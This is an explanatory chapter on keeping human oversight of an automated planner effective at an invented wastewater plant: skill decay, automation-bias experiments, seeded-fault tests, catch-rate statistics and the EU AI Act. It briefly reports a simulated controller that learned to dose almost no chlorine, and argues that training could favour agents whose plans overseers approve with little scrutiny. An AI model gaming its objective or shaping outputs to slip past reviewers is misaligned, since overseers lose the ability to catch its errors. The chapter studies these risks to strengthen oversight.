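For the riverbed, the scientist can compare changes above and below the outfall. On-off periods don't work there, because insects and worms that die in one period won't return in the next. Suppose a survey before the planner started found 20 kinds of insect upstream and 17 downstream, and a survey a year later finds 18 upstream and 11 downstream. The river lost two kinds for reasons unconnected with the plant, so the discharge may account for four of the six lost downstream. Those four could also have been lost because of a new source of pollution between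 the two sites, or a change at the plant unrelated to the planner.

Such evidence arrives late. If the planner starts in October and the first survey is in April, it will have issued more than 17,000 plans by then. Stopping it may not end the harm, since phosphorus that has settled in the riverbed can feed algae for years. The scientist therefore needs earlier signs, such as the total phosphorus discharged each month and the oxygen in the river before dawn, when it is usually lowest.

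Whoever takes independent measurements also needs the power to act on them. At Taum Sauk, the superintendent lowered the water level in October 2005 and came under pressure because less water meant less electricity to sell. He told police that people above and below him wanted an explanation, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*. A scientist who asks a plant to give up its energy savings because of a river survey can expect similar questions, and his evidence will often be less certain than the loose pipe at Taum Sauk.

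The plant can make this easier by agreeing on the responses before any results arrive:

| Finding | Immediate response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory result above a permit limit | Repeat the test, and return the planner to its narrow range | Operator or scientist |
| A monthly phosphorus gap of more than twice its error | Fallback control sets the iron dose | Scientist |
| Low oxygen below the outfall but not above it, three nights in a row | Fallback control sets the oxygen, and the operator checks that ammonia falls | Operator or scientist |
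| A greater loss of insects below the outfall than above it | The planner returns to advisory mode while the scientist investigates | Scientist |

None of these responses should need the plant manager's approval, just as moving the planner back a stage does not. A false alarm does little harm, since a month without the planner loses about 18,000 kWh in savings, while damage to the river may last for years. The planner should restart only after the manager and the scientist both agree and write down what caused the finding and which measurement will show whether the problem has returned.

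## Keeping people skilled enough to check

When a laboratory result or river survey points to harm, staff at the hypothetical wastewater plant restrict the planner or switch it off, and take back some of its work. By then the planner may have chosen nearly every set point for a year. The operator has to do a job she has hardly practised, and her lack of practice may also have kept her from noticing the problem sooner.

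### Four skills and how they fade

Checking a planner draws on four skills. An operator can lose one and keep the others, so each needs its own warning sign.

| Skill | What it lets the operator do | How its loss shows |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Bring ammonia down without making the oxygen swing | More corrections and bigger swings around the target |
| Diagnosis | Tell a drifting analyser from a failing blower | She takes longer, or blames whatever failed last time |
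| A mental model of the process | Predict ammonia three hours from now | Her forecasts are no better than assuming that nothing will change |
| Knowledge of how the planner fails | Know which entry in a plan to doubt | Her reviews get shorter, but she approves as many plans as before |

The last warning sign is a drop in review times, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking alongside approval rates. A drop is ambiguous, because operators also speed up as they get better at the job.

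Researchers have not measured separately how fast experienced plant operators lose each skill. Operators lose their picture of the plant's current state first, since they have to rebuild it at the start of every shift. The evidence for their other skills comes from research on trained skills in general. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles and found substantial loss when people stopped using a skill.

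Longer initial training doesn't necessarily keep skills from fading. A review by the US research organisation MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which 465 students practised a manual tracking task for either one hour or eight. After two years without practice, the two groups performed equally well. In a related experiment, however, students with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their old level. Extra training may therefore speed up relearning, but this helps an operator only if she gets a chance to relearn before an emergency.

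Real emergencies are too rare to give operators enough practice. Suppose a plant has eight operators, one on duty at a time, and its automated planner unexpectedly hands over control four times a year. Each operator then takes over once every two years on average. The chance that a given operator has no takeover in a year is (7/8)⁴, or 59%.

### Two weeks without practice

Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum, have studied forgetting with a simulator called WaTrSim, short for Waste Water Treatment Simulation. The simulated plant has tanks, valves, heaters and a column that separate waste water into clean water and gas, so it resembles a small chemical works more than a sewage plant. Participants have to start it up in three or four minutes by completing at least 13 steps in the right order and at the right time. Starting a plant is a good test because it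 is a rare task that operators often do by hand.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, report three experiments, each with 80 engineering students who were new to the task. In the first week, the students trained for two hours and had to reach a minimum output without help. A week later, three of the four groups had a refresher of about half an hour:

- Practice: four start-ups, with the manual at hand.
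- Skill test: a single start-up, alone with the experimenter and without help, after a story about a small town that depended on the result.
- Symbolic rehearsal: exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order or finding errors in a sequence, without running the plant.

The fourth group had no refresher. In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help. The table gives the average litres of purified gas.

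| Procedure | No refresher, in training | No refresher, third week | Rehearsal, third week | Skill test, third week | Practice, third week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 337 | 83 | 113 | 135 | 207 |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 396 | 19 | 1 | 160 | 106 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 157 | 159 | 294 |

The drop from the first column to the second overstates the decline, because the training figure is each student's best of four attempts, while the later figure is their first attempt. But the first attempt is what matters in an emergency, and most of the output was lost after two weeks.

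The differences between refreshers are less certain because results varied widely within each group. For the procedure that depended on a temperature, Frank and Kluge could not show that refreshers as a whole raised output. When they pooled the mistakes from all three experiments, people with a refresher made fewer than people without one, and people who practiced made fewer than people who took the skill test. The skill test and the rehearsal did not differ reliably.

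Frank and Kluge nevertheless suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. In their procedure, though, the skill test and practice each take about 30 minutes, and students practised in groups of four but took the test one at a time. For a plant with one trainer, practice looks like the better choice. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the skill test, because people had one attempt in the test and four in practice.

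The students' monitoring suffered as well as their output. During the start-up, they also had to check the level of one tank every 50 seconds. In the experiment with a fixed order of steps, the group without a refresher went from 1.9 of the three possible checks in training to 0.3 in the third week, while the group that practised went from 1.8 to 1.2. This is probably because people who have to think hard about the next step have no attention left for anything else. An operator at the invented plant who is struggling to run the blowers by hand may likewise stop looking at the storm tank.

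Being watched can make this worse. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019), some of the 76 students spent ten minutes before the final start-up doing a mock job interview and mental arithmetic on camera, in front of two cold interviewers. The stress reduced their tank checks but not their output. Managers who gather behind an operator when the planner fails could have the same effect.

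People can also remember a procedure without being able to carry it out. Kluge and Frank's earlier paper, *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), compared four refreshers in two studies of 68 people each. Practising the start-up or demonstrating it preserved the skill. Rehearsing it on paper or taking a knowledge test preserved knowledge of the procedure, but the skill still declined moderately. A plant that checks its operators with a yearly written exam could miss this decline in skill.

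All these participants were beginners with a few hours' training, and the gaps lasted weeks. Frank and Kluge expect experience on the job to slow the loss but not stop it. They also draw on a theory that learned skills stay in long-term memory but people lose access to them, which would explain how half an hour can restore so much. An operator with 20 years of manual control experience should do far better after two weeks than these students did, but these experiments don't show how she would do after two years.

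### Training with a planner that fails

Practice at running the plant doesn't teach an operator when to doubt the planner. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether people learn this from seeing automation fail during training. They used AutoCAMS, a simulator of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can check the aid by calling up tank levels, flows and graphs, each of which disappears after ten seconds.

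In the first of these experiments, by Elin Bahner, Anke Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, some trainees saw the aid give false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might be wrong. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But according to *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, they did not check the system more often while the aid was silent. They had learned to distrust the aid's diagnoses but still relied on it to raise the alarm.

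Bahner and colleagues then tested the reverse and analysed results from 23 engineering students. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for about half of the students, and the experimenter made sure they knew. The others trained with an aid that made no errors, but were warned that it could fail. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then did not report the tenth.

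| Error in the test | Warned only | Met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a false diagnosis at the end | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone had little effect, but after one real miss the first group had learned almost as much as the second group had from training. Neither group learned anything about false diagnoses from missed alarms. Students who spotted the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

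With so few students, each person accounts for about nine percentage points in the missed-alarm rows, but a larger experiment had results in the same direction. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students work with the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 who had already seen it fail once that day followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. Whether the aid had been right five or twenty times beforehand made no clear difference.

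Five of those 11 students still erred after calling up every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A checklist showing that an operator opened the right screens is therefore weak evidence that she understood them. The invented plant could ask its operator to write down which reading would contradict the planner, and its actual value, before she accepts a diagnosis. That seems worth trying, but these experiments didn't test it.

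*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The Berlin results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people always followed the false advice. But the results also give a reason to keep training people, because experience of a particular failure made that failure much easier to catch.

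Operators at the invented plant should therefore practise each kind of failure separately. In one drill, the planner gives no warning while a blower loses capacity. In another, it wrongly reports a blower fault when the ammonia analyser has drifted. In a third, it issues a sensible-looking plan that relies on a pump that is out of service in the workshop. The Berlin test sessions lasted two hours at most, so the plant can't assume that the effect of one drill will last a year.

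### Experienced people at work

Students in a laboratory may forget faster than professionals who practise related skills every day, but evidence from professionals is harder to find and interpret. The most discussed recent example is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera.

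The study looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Chance would not easily explain this fall of six percentage points.

The cause is less clear. Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so the patients whom doctors examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. The centres were also busier. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The study measured how well doctors worked without the aid, which corresponds to running the invented plant by hand, but not how often they caught the AI's mistakes.

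River forecasting is closer to the environmental scientist's work. *Automation and human expertise in operational river forecasting* (2016), by Thomas Pagano and colleagues, reviews the role people play in it. A forecaster can discard readings from a broken rain gauge, adjust a model when the river rises faster than predicted, or account for a dam release that the model leaves out. To do this well, the forecaster needs to have followed the river beforehand and been wrong about it a few times. If an automatic system issues the routine forecasts and a person steps in only for floods, that person has to do the hardest part of the job without easier cases to learn from.

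The scientist at the invented plant can protect himself by continuing to make his own forecasts, for example of the lowest oxygen in the river each week. The operator can do the same for ammonia. To see whether a forecaster still knows something useful, the plant can compare the forecasts with the simplest possible one, that nothing will change:

Forecast score = 1 − (forecaster's average error ÷ average error of assuming no change)

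Suppose that in January the operator's ammonia predictions are wrong by 0.4 mg/L on average and the no-change forecast is wrong by 0.8, which gives her a score of 0.5. In July she is wrong by 0.54 and the no-change forecast by 0.6, which gives her a score of 0.1. Her error has grown by only 0.14 mg/L, but her predictions are now barely better than a forecast that needs no knowledge of the plant. The score divides her error by the no-change forecast's error because ammonia is harder to predict in some seasons than in others.

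### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In an August 2026 position paper on AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need critical thinking, vigilance and knowledge of the work to oversee an agent, but exercise these less as the agent does more. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve more readily, developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and training then favours agents whose plans are easy to skim and accept.

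The paper has no new experiment. Its evidence includes programmers' accounts of losing concentration, studies of over-reliance on chatbots, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it comes from industrial plants, so readers have to judge each part of the argument separately.

The claim that people lose skills they stop using carries over best to plant operation, because the WaTrSim results support it on a much closer task. But those results don't show that supervision itself does harm. If the harm comes only from lack of practice, an operator who supervises the planner on most days and runs the plant by hand on others should stay competent. If long hours of supervision also dull her attention, the plant will have to shorten the periods of supervision too. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display gives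 some reason to think that attention fades within a shift, but there is less reason to think that the effect builds up over years.

The feedback loop affects only planners that learn from operators' approvals. A planner that minimises electricity and chemical costs within fixed limits doesn't, but if the supplier retrained it on the recommendations that operators accepted, it could learn to propose changes that they approve with little scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. A simpler rule for the invented plant would be to train the planner on measured results instead of approvals.

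One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. Operators at Yokkaichi did become comfortable with their planner, but that doesn't show they could catch its mistakes. Licensed nuclear crews' performance often held up under more automation, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the experiments tested crews in simulator sessions, not after years with a planner.

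### What each remedy costs

Four remedies would give people at the invented plant more practice. The costs assume eight operators who each work about 91 twelve-hour shifts a year, and a planner that saves 600 kWh a day.

| Remedy | Yearly cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the plant by hand, four shifts per operator | 32 shifts × 300 kWh = 9,600 kWh, about 4% of the planner's savings | Practice did best overall in WaTrSim, though with beginners on a simulator | Too risky in storms |
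| Simulator drills, 12 hours per operator | 96 hours of staff time, plus the simulator and its upkeep | Experiments on start-ups and on failures of automation | People may learn the simulator's mistakes |
| Forecasting before seeing the planner's answer, five minutes a shift | About 8 hours per operator | Research on anchoring, but no trial at a plant | Doesn't train manual control |
| Rotation between supervision and other work | More handovers, and more people to train | Mostly argument | Each person may get less practice |

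Forecasting first takes so little effort that the plant can start at once. Mitchell and colleagues call this "pre-commitment" and recommend it as a guard against anchoring. They concede that people may dislike systems that make them think first, and an operator who finds the exercise pointless will copy yesterday's number. Showing her the forecast score gives her a reason to take the exercise seriously.

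During a hand-run shift, the operator should choose the oxygen set point and the iron dose herself, within the operating envelope and with every interlock active. If she only switches the planner off, fallback control holds the oxygen at 2 mg/L and she gets no practice. In dry weather she has a few hours to correct a mistake, and a second person can take over if ammonia rises.

Operators should use the simulator to practice handling storms and broken equipment. Wastewater plants already use simulators for this kind of training. *Using Simulators to Innovate Operator Training* describes how San Mateo, California, used them to prepare operators for wet weather and a new membrane process as the city expanded its plant. This example shows that the method has been used, but not how much the operators improved. The invented plant should keep its training simulator separate from the planner's model,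 as it does with the simulator that checks plans, or operators will learn the model's errors.

Rotation is the weakest of the four on its own. Moving an operator between supervision and maintenance may give her a break from monitoring, but it doesn't teach her to control ammonia. If the plant spreads the same 32 hand-run shifts over 16 people instead of eight, each person gets two a year instead of four. Rotation helps most when people alternate between doing a task with the planner and doing it without, which is a form of practice.

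### A year at the invented plant

The schedule below combines the first three remedies. No experiment has established its intervals, so the plant should treat them as a starting point and shorten them if skills fade between sessions.

| When | Operators | Environmental scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Every shift | At a fixed time, forecast ammonia three hours ahead and choose an oxygen set point before opening the plan | – |
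| Every week | – | Forecast the lowest oxygen in the river |
| Every month | Thirty minutes in the simulator on one procedure from start to finish, such as a restart after a power cut | Estimate the month's phosphorus discharge before reading the planner's figure |
| Every quarter | One hand-run shift each, in dry weather | Join one of these shifts and take samples with the operator |
| April and October | A three-hour drill in which the planner misses a fault, misdiagnoses one and relies on a false assumption | Join the drill and decide what to do about an unclear river result |
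| After a major change to the planner or the plant | An extra drill on what has changed | Review which outcomes the change could affect |

The monthly sessions take six hours a year and the two drills take another six, for a total of 12 hours per operator. At least one drill should take place at night, and one should have the plant manager in the room, because Kluge and colleagues found that social stress reduced monitoring. In that drill, a second person could read out the storm tank's level every few minutes so that the operator doesn't have to remember it.

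In a year when the scientist is also switching the planner on and off to measure its effects, the hand-run shifts need not reduce savings, because they can take place while the planner is already off. He leaves the first three weeks of each six-week period without the planner out of his measurements. If the eight operators take one hand-run shift each in the first four days, the plant still has 17 days on ordinary fallback control before his measurements begin. If solids stay in the plant for ten days on average, about 18% of those present at the end of the hand-run shifts would still be there when he starts measuring, so he may prefer to wait a few days longer.

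The plant should also track how well operators retain their skills between sessions. If they regularly need two attempts at a restart that they managed first time a month earlier, they need to practice it more than once a month. If they still get it right after three months, the time is better spent on something else. Rare procedures with many steps in a fixed order probably need the most frequent practice, because operators do nothing similar in their daily work.

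### Staff who have never run the plant by hand

A refresher can restore access to a skill that someone already has. An operator who joins after the planner is installed has no such skill, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire its foundations. This is a new form of Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators. At the invented plant, the missing skill would stay hidden for years because a new operator and a veteran look equally competent while the planner is working.

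New staff should therefore learn the plant before they learn the planner:

1. In the simulator, with no planner, the trainee learns to bring the plant through a morning peak and a blower failure.
2. She runs the real plant by hand for 12 shifts beside an experienced operator, some in winter and some in summer. This costs 3,600 kWh in lost savings.
3. She supervises the planner, but writes her own forecast and set point every two hours instead of once a shift.
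4. She goes through drills on each kind of planner failure.
5. She gets authority to approve plans alone after she has controlled the plant and diagnosed a fault without help. A written exam can supplement this test but can't replace it.

Spreading the hand-run shifts over two seasons makes the training last at least six months, and managers at a short-staffed plant will be tempted to shorten it. They could instead let the trainee work alone sooner with narrower authority. For example, she could switch the planner off at any time but would phone a colleague before approving a plan to empty the storm tank.

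Finding people to teach manual operation is harder than scheduling the practice, because the operators who once ran the plant by hand will retire. Before they leave, the plant can record what they do on manual shifts and why, such as why one of them raised the oxygen half an hour before ammonia began to climb. It can also keep the sensor records from its worst nights and replay them in the simulator. A trainee could then work through a storm that nearly overflowed the tank ten years before she arrived, and compare her decisions with those of the operator on duty.

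## Testing whether the oversight catches errors

Practice should make staff at the hypothetical wastewater plant better at catching the planner's errors, but real errors are too rare to show whether it does. If one plan in a thousand is harmful, an inspector who pulls 50 plans at random from the log has a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones. The plant therefore has to test its staff with seeded faults, which are errors that someone inserts on purpose, under safe conditions, to see whether the staff find them.

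X-ray screening already uses the method. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them.

### Why approval and override rates prove little

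Plants can easily count how often operators approve or override a planner, but the counts are hard to interpret. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The rate could be that high because the tool is accurate and officers check it carefully, or because officers accept its recommendations without checking them.

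Suppose two operators at the invented plant are each asked to approve 1,000 plans, ten of which are harmful. Both reject ten plans, an override rate of 1%, but one rejects eight harmful plans and two sound ones, while the other rejects ten sound plans and approves every harmful one.

Override rates also depend on what managers allow. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and advisers were formally allowed to change its answer. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Setting a target for overrides would be no better than discouraging them, since an operator could meet it by rejecting harmless plans.

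### A test procedure

Someone outside the plant's shift team should start by listing credible failures, using past incidents and covering wrong measurements, faulty calculations, outdated models and missing objectives. Each failure needs a deadline, taken from the time budget.

| Seeded fault | Where | Who should catch it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia analyser reads 2 mg/L too low | Simulator | Operator | 120 minutes, which leaves 60 for the process to recover |
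| Plan confuses litres per second with m³ per hour | Held-back plan | Operator | Before approval |
| Storm plan relies on a pump that is in the workshop | Held-back plan | Operator | Before approval |
| Blower A delivers 80% of its expected airflow | Simulator | Operator | Before the first oxygen alarm |
| Iron dose falls every dry weekend | Copy of a month's records | Environmental scientist | Before the monthly phosphorus report |
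| Nitrous oxide rises as electricity use falls | Copy of a season's records | Environmental scientist | Before the quarterly review |

A test plan appears on the approval screen like any other, but software outside the planner stops it from reaching the controllers, which keep running the last approved plan. As soon as the operator accepts or rejects the test plan, she sees a message that it was a test. A test leader watches remotely and cancels the test if a real alarm sounds or a storm is coming.

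False sensor readings used for testing should appear only in the simulator, never on the live screen. An operator who saw one on the live screen might change the real process in response, or miss a real problem that the false reading covers up.

For each fault, the test leader records when it became visible, when the operator noticed it, when she named the right cause and when she corrected it. The fault counts as caught only if the correction came in time. Suppose the analyser reads too low and ammonia would breach the permit after 180 minutes. One operator notices at 35 minutes, finds the cause at 95 and corrects the set point at 105, so the process recovers at 165. Another notices at 50 minutes and corrects the set point at 125. The process would not recover until 185 minutes, so the plant records a miss even though she found the fault and made the right correction.

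The timing of the tests matters as much as their content. The EDPS notes that vigilance falls when errors are rare, so a session with ten faults in one afternoon would only measure how people perform when they expect trouble. The plant should choose the dates at random, hold at least half of the tests on nights and weekends, and run some after at least four weeks without a drill or a real fault. Staff should know that tests happen but not when. For simulator tests, the leader calls the operator in without notice while a colleague covers the control room.

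Even so, the score will probably be too favourable. Regular seeded faults keep people alert, which is why X-ray screening uses them. Staff who get 40 a year may therefore catch more faults than they would without seeding. Seeded faults also cover only the failures that somebody thought of.

Professionals can do badly on such tests. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Reading mammograms is very different from running a treatment plant, but the result is a reason to test veteran operators as well as new ones.

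The plant should not use the results to grade individuals. Eight operators who share 40 faults a year get five each, which is far too few to separate skill from luck. If an operator misses a fault, it is more useful to find out what the screen showed her and how many other alarms she was handling.

### What a 60% catch rate means

The planner issues 35,040 plans a year. Suppose 0.1% of them, or about 35, are harmful. Staff catch 60% of those in time, either at approval or on the screen, and flag 2% of the sound plans as suspect.

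| Plans in a year | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 21 | 14 | 35 |
| Sound | 700 | 34,305 | 35,005 |
| All | 721 | 34,319 | 35,040 |

Fourteen harmful plans run their course, or more than one a month. Of the 721 flags, only 21 are real errors:

21 ÷ 721 = 2.9%

Staff wrongly flag only one in 50 sound plans, but there are a thousand sound plans for every harmful one, so incorrect flags outnumber correct ones by at least 20 to one.

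False alarms wear down operators' attention. The plant gets about two flags a day, but only one every 17 days is real. If each flag takes 40 minutes to investigate, the work adds up to about 480 hours a year. Each operator handles about 90 flags a year, of which two or three are real, so she learns that a flag is almost always a false alarm.

She may then start to demand stronger evidence before she flags a plan. To estimate the effect, it helps to treat monitoring as signal detection, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, do in a framework for human oversight that came out of a 2025 research seminar. An overseer picks up cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act. The standard model assumes that her suspicion varies from plan to plan along a bell curve, with one curve for sound plans and another, of the same width but further up the scale, for harmful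 ones. The distance between the two peaks, d′, measures how well she can tell them apart:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-flag rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. At the invented plant, d′ = 0.25 − (−2.05) = 2.3. If operators became stricter and flagged only 0.5% of sound plans, d′ would stay the same and the catch rate would fall to 39%. False flags would drop from 700 to 175, but the number of harmful plans getting through would rise from 14 to 21.

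Telling people to be more careful leads them to catch more harmful plans, but also to flag more good ones by mistake. To do better on both counts, they need evidence that separates good plans from harmful ones more clearly, such as the airflow of each blower or a second simulator's prediction. If that evidence raised d′ to 3, they would catch 83% of harmful plans while still wrongly flagging only 2% of good ones.

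False flags can also do harm directly. If 1% of the 700 false flags lead an operator to replace a sound plan with a damaging one, people prevent 21 harmful plans a year and introduce seven. The most demanding standard for oversight in Gaube and colleagues' paper covers such cases, because it requires people to intervene on errors and leave sound outputs alone. The plant should therefore record what happened after each override.

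### What twenty tests can show

Suppose staff catch 15 of 20 seeded faults in the first six months. The catch rate is 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could be quite different. The exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 91%. At 35 harmful plans a year, the plant could be missing between about three and 17 of them.

| Result | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
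| 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 65% to 83% |

The plant could catch all 20 faults in a test and still be missing one harmful plan in six overall. At 40 faults a year, it would need two and a half years to reach 100, and by then it may have changed the planner, the display or half its staff.

Comparisons between groups are weaker still. Suppose staff catch 15 of 20 faults by day and 11 of 20 at night. If the shifts were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about a third of the time. The difference is a reason to look at how the night shift works, but the plant shouldn't announce a finding until it has combined several years of results.

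These intervals are also accurate only if the tests are independent and seeded faults are as hard to spot as real ones. If the same operator takes eight of the 20 tests, or if the test leader chooses mostly obvious errors, the true uncertainty is greater than calculated.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

If each reviewer misses 40% of harmful plans and their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers together would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, or fewer than six a year. But two people who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things, so the combined miss rate is likely to be higher.

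Suppose 30% of harmful plans leave no trace on the screen, for instance because the pump list is out of date. A reviewer who catches 60% of all harmful plans therefore catches 86% of those visible on the screen. A second, equally skilled reviewer using the same screen raises that to 98%, which is only 69% of all harmful plans. The plant still misses 11 harmful plans a year, so the second reviewer has prevented three misses rather than the eight expected from the simple calculation.

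The EDPS recommends involving a second person in critical decisions, either in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, one person decides and the other confirms or challenges the decision. In parallel, both judge without knowing the other's answer, so the first judgement can't bias the second. This doesn't help if both people read the same faulty sensor.

Two reviewers can also each assume that the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues worked through the example of a company that uses AI to assess job interviews. By writing down who decides what, they found this risk between two people who were both formally responsible.

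At the invented plant, the second person should look at different evidence from the operator before she sees the plan or her colleague's verdict. She could read the maintenance log and walk past the pumps while the operator checks the arithmetic on the screen. Each should be responsible for one part of the check, so that neither can rely on the other to cover it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

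The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for the systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers have to be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
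- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits.

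Neither the Act nor the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance criteria for oversight are hard to turn into something a tester can measure. A plant could therefore have a stop button, a training certificate and a named overseer without knowing whether that person would notice a harmful plan.

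The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III of the Act classes AI systems as high-risk when they serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, high-risk systems in use before that date are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A municipal treatment works could fall into that group, whereas a private operator with the same planner might never have to comply.

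### Is a cost optimiser a safety component?

A planner that only minimises spending on electricity and chemicals may still legally count as safety equipment, depending on what it is for and what happens when it fails.

The amendment changed the definition of a safety component. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an AI system or other component can qualify if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the provider determine that purpose and excludes systems that only optimise performance. The planner has no safety function if the supplier sells it only as a way to save electricity, but it probably has one if the supplier also advertises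 protection against sewage overflows that could flood homes.

The rule on failure limits how far a supplier can rely on its own description of a system. Under a new paragraph, Article 6(1a), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation are not safety components. Article 6(1b) overrides this where a failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a planner might set the chlorine dose in a drinking-water network at the lowest cost. If it learned to add almost no chlorine, as one controller did in simulations by Monsia and colleagues, people could fall ill. That planner looks like a safety component, however its supplier describes it.

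The amended text is unclear on whether to judge a failure with or without the separate safeguards, such as interlocks, around the system. Draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page suggest that safeguards count. They place a tool that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid outside the high-risk class because other systems handle the core safety functions. By that reasoning, a cost optimiser inside a strong operating envelope is probably not a safety component, but one that could set a dangerous dose with nothing to stop it probably is.

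Some examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) seem inconsistent with its position on human involvement. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. The difference seems to depend partly on the operator's role in the decision, yet the guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. A provider may be able to get an exemption by showing that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, but running a planner in advisory mode is not enough to take it out of the high-risk class. The guidelines were still a draft for consultation in May 2026, and the final version may resolve the conflict.

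Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the date Article 6(1a) starts to apply. If that is right, the Annex III rules will apply for eight months before the explicit exclusion for optimisers does. During that time, a supplier would have to rely on the new definition alone.

Another reason the invented plant is probably outside the Annex III entry is that the entry covers the supply of water, and the plant treats sewage. The European Commission includes a system that predicts sewage overflows, but only where they affect drinking water. The definition also concerns danger to people and property. A planner that slowly depletes a river's oxygen could do serious damage without endangering either, so most of the environmental scientist's concerns fall outside this part of the Act, though the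 discharge permit still applies.

Even if a planner isn't high-risk, the amended Article 4 requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The plant can use the abilities listed in Article 14 to plan its tests, whether or not the law requires it to. For example, it can time how long an operator takes to stop the planner and reach a safe state, which for a sewage works means fallback control.

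### What an auditor should ask to see

The EDPS wants regular external audits that examine the people and their working conditions as well as the software. Its paper lists assumptions that organisations make about oversight and gives a case in which each one failed. Gaube and colleagues set out what monitoring and intervention need in order to work. An auditor at the invented plant can use both sources to draw up a list of evidence to request.

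| What oversight needs | Assumption that may be wrong | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The right information arrives in time | The planner will hand over control in unusual conditions | Simulator runs in conditions the planner has not met, with the time of each warning |
| The operator notices it | Automation doesn't influence her judgement | All seeded-fault results, including misses, by shift |
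| She interprets it correctly | Explanations improve oversight | Her written diagnoses next to the true faults, with and without the planner's explanations |
| She is able to act | She has the authority to decide | Her written authority, and what managers did after the last ten rejections |
| The action works | The override mechanism is adequate | Timed switches to fallback control on the real plant, by day and night |

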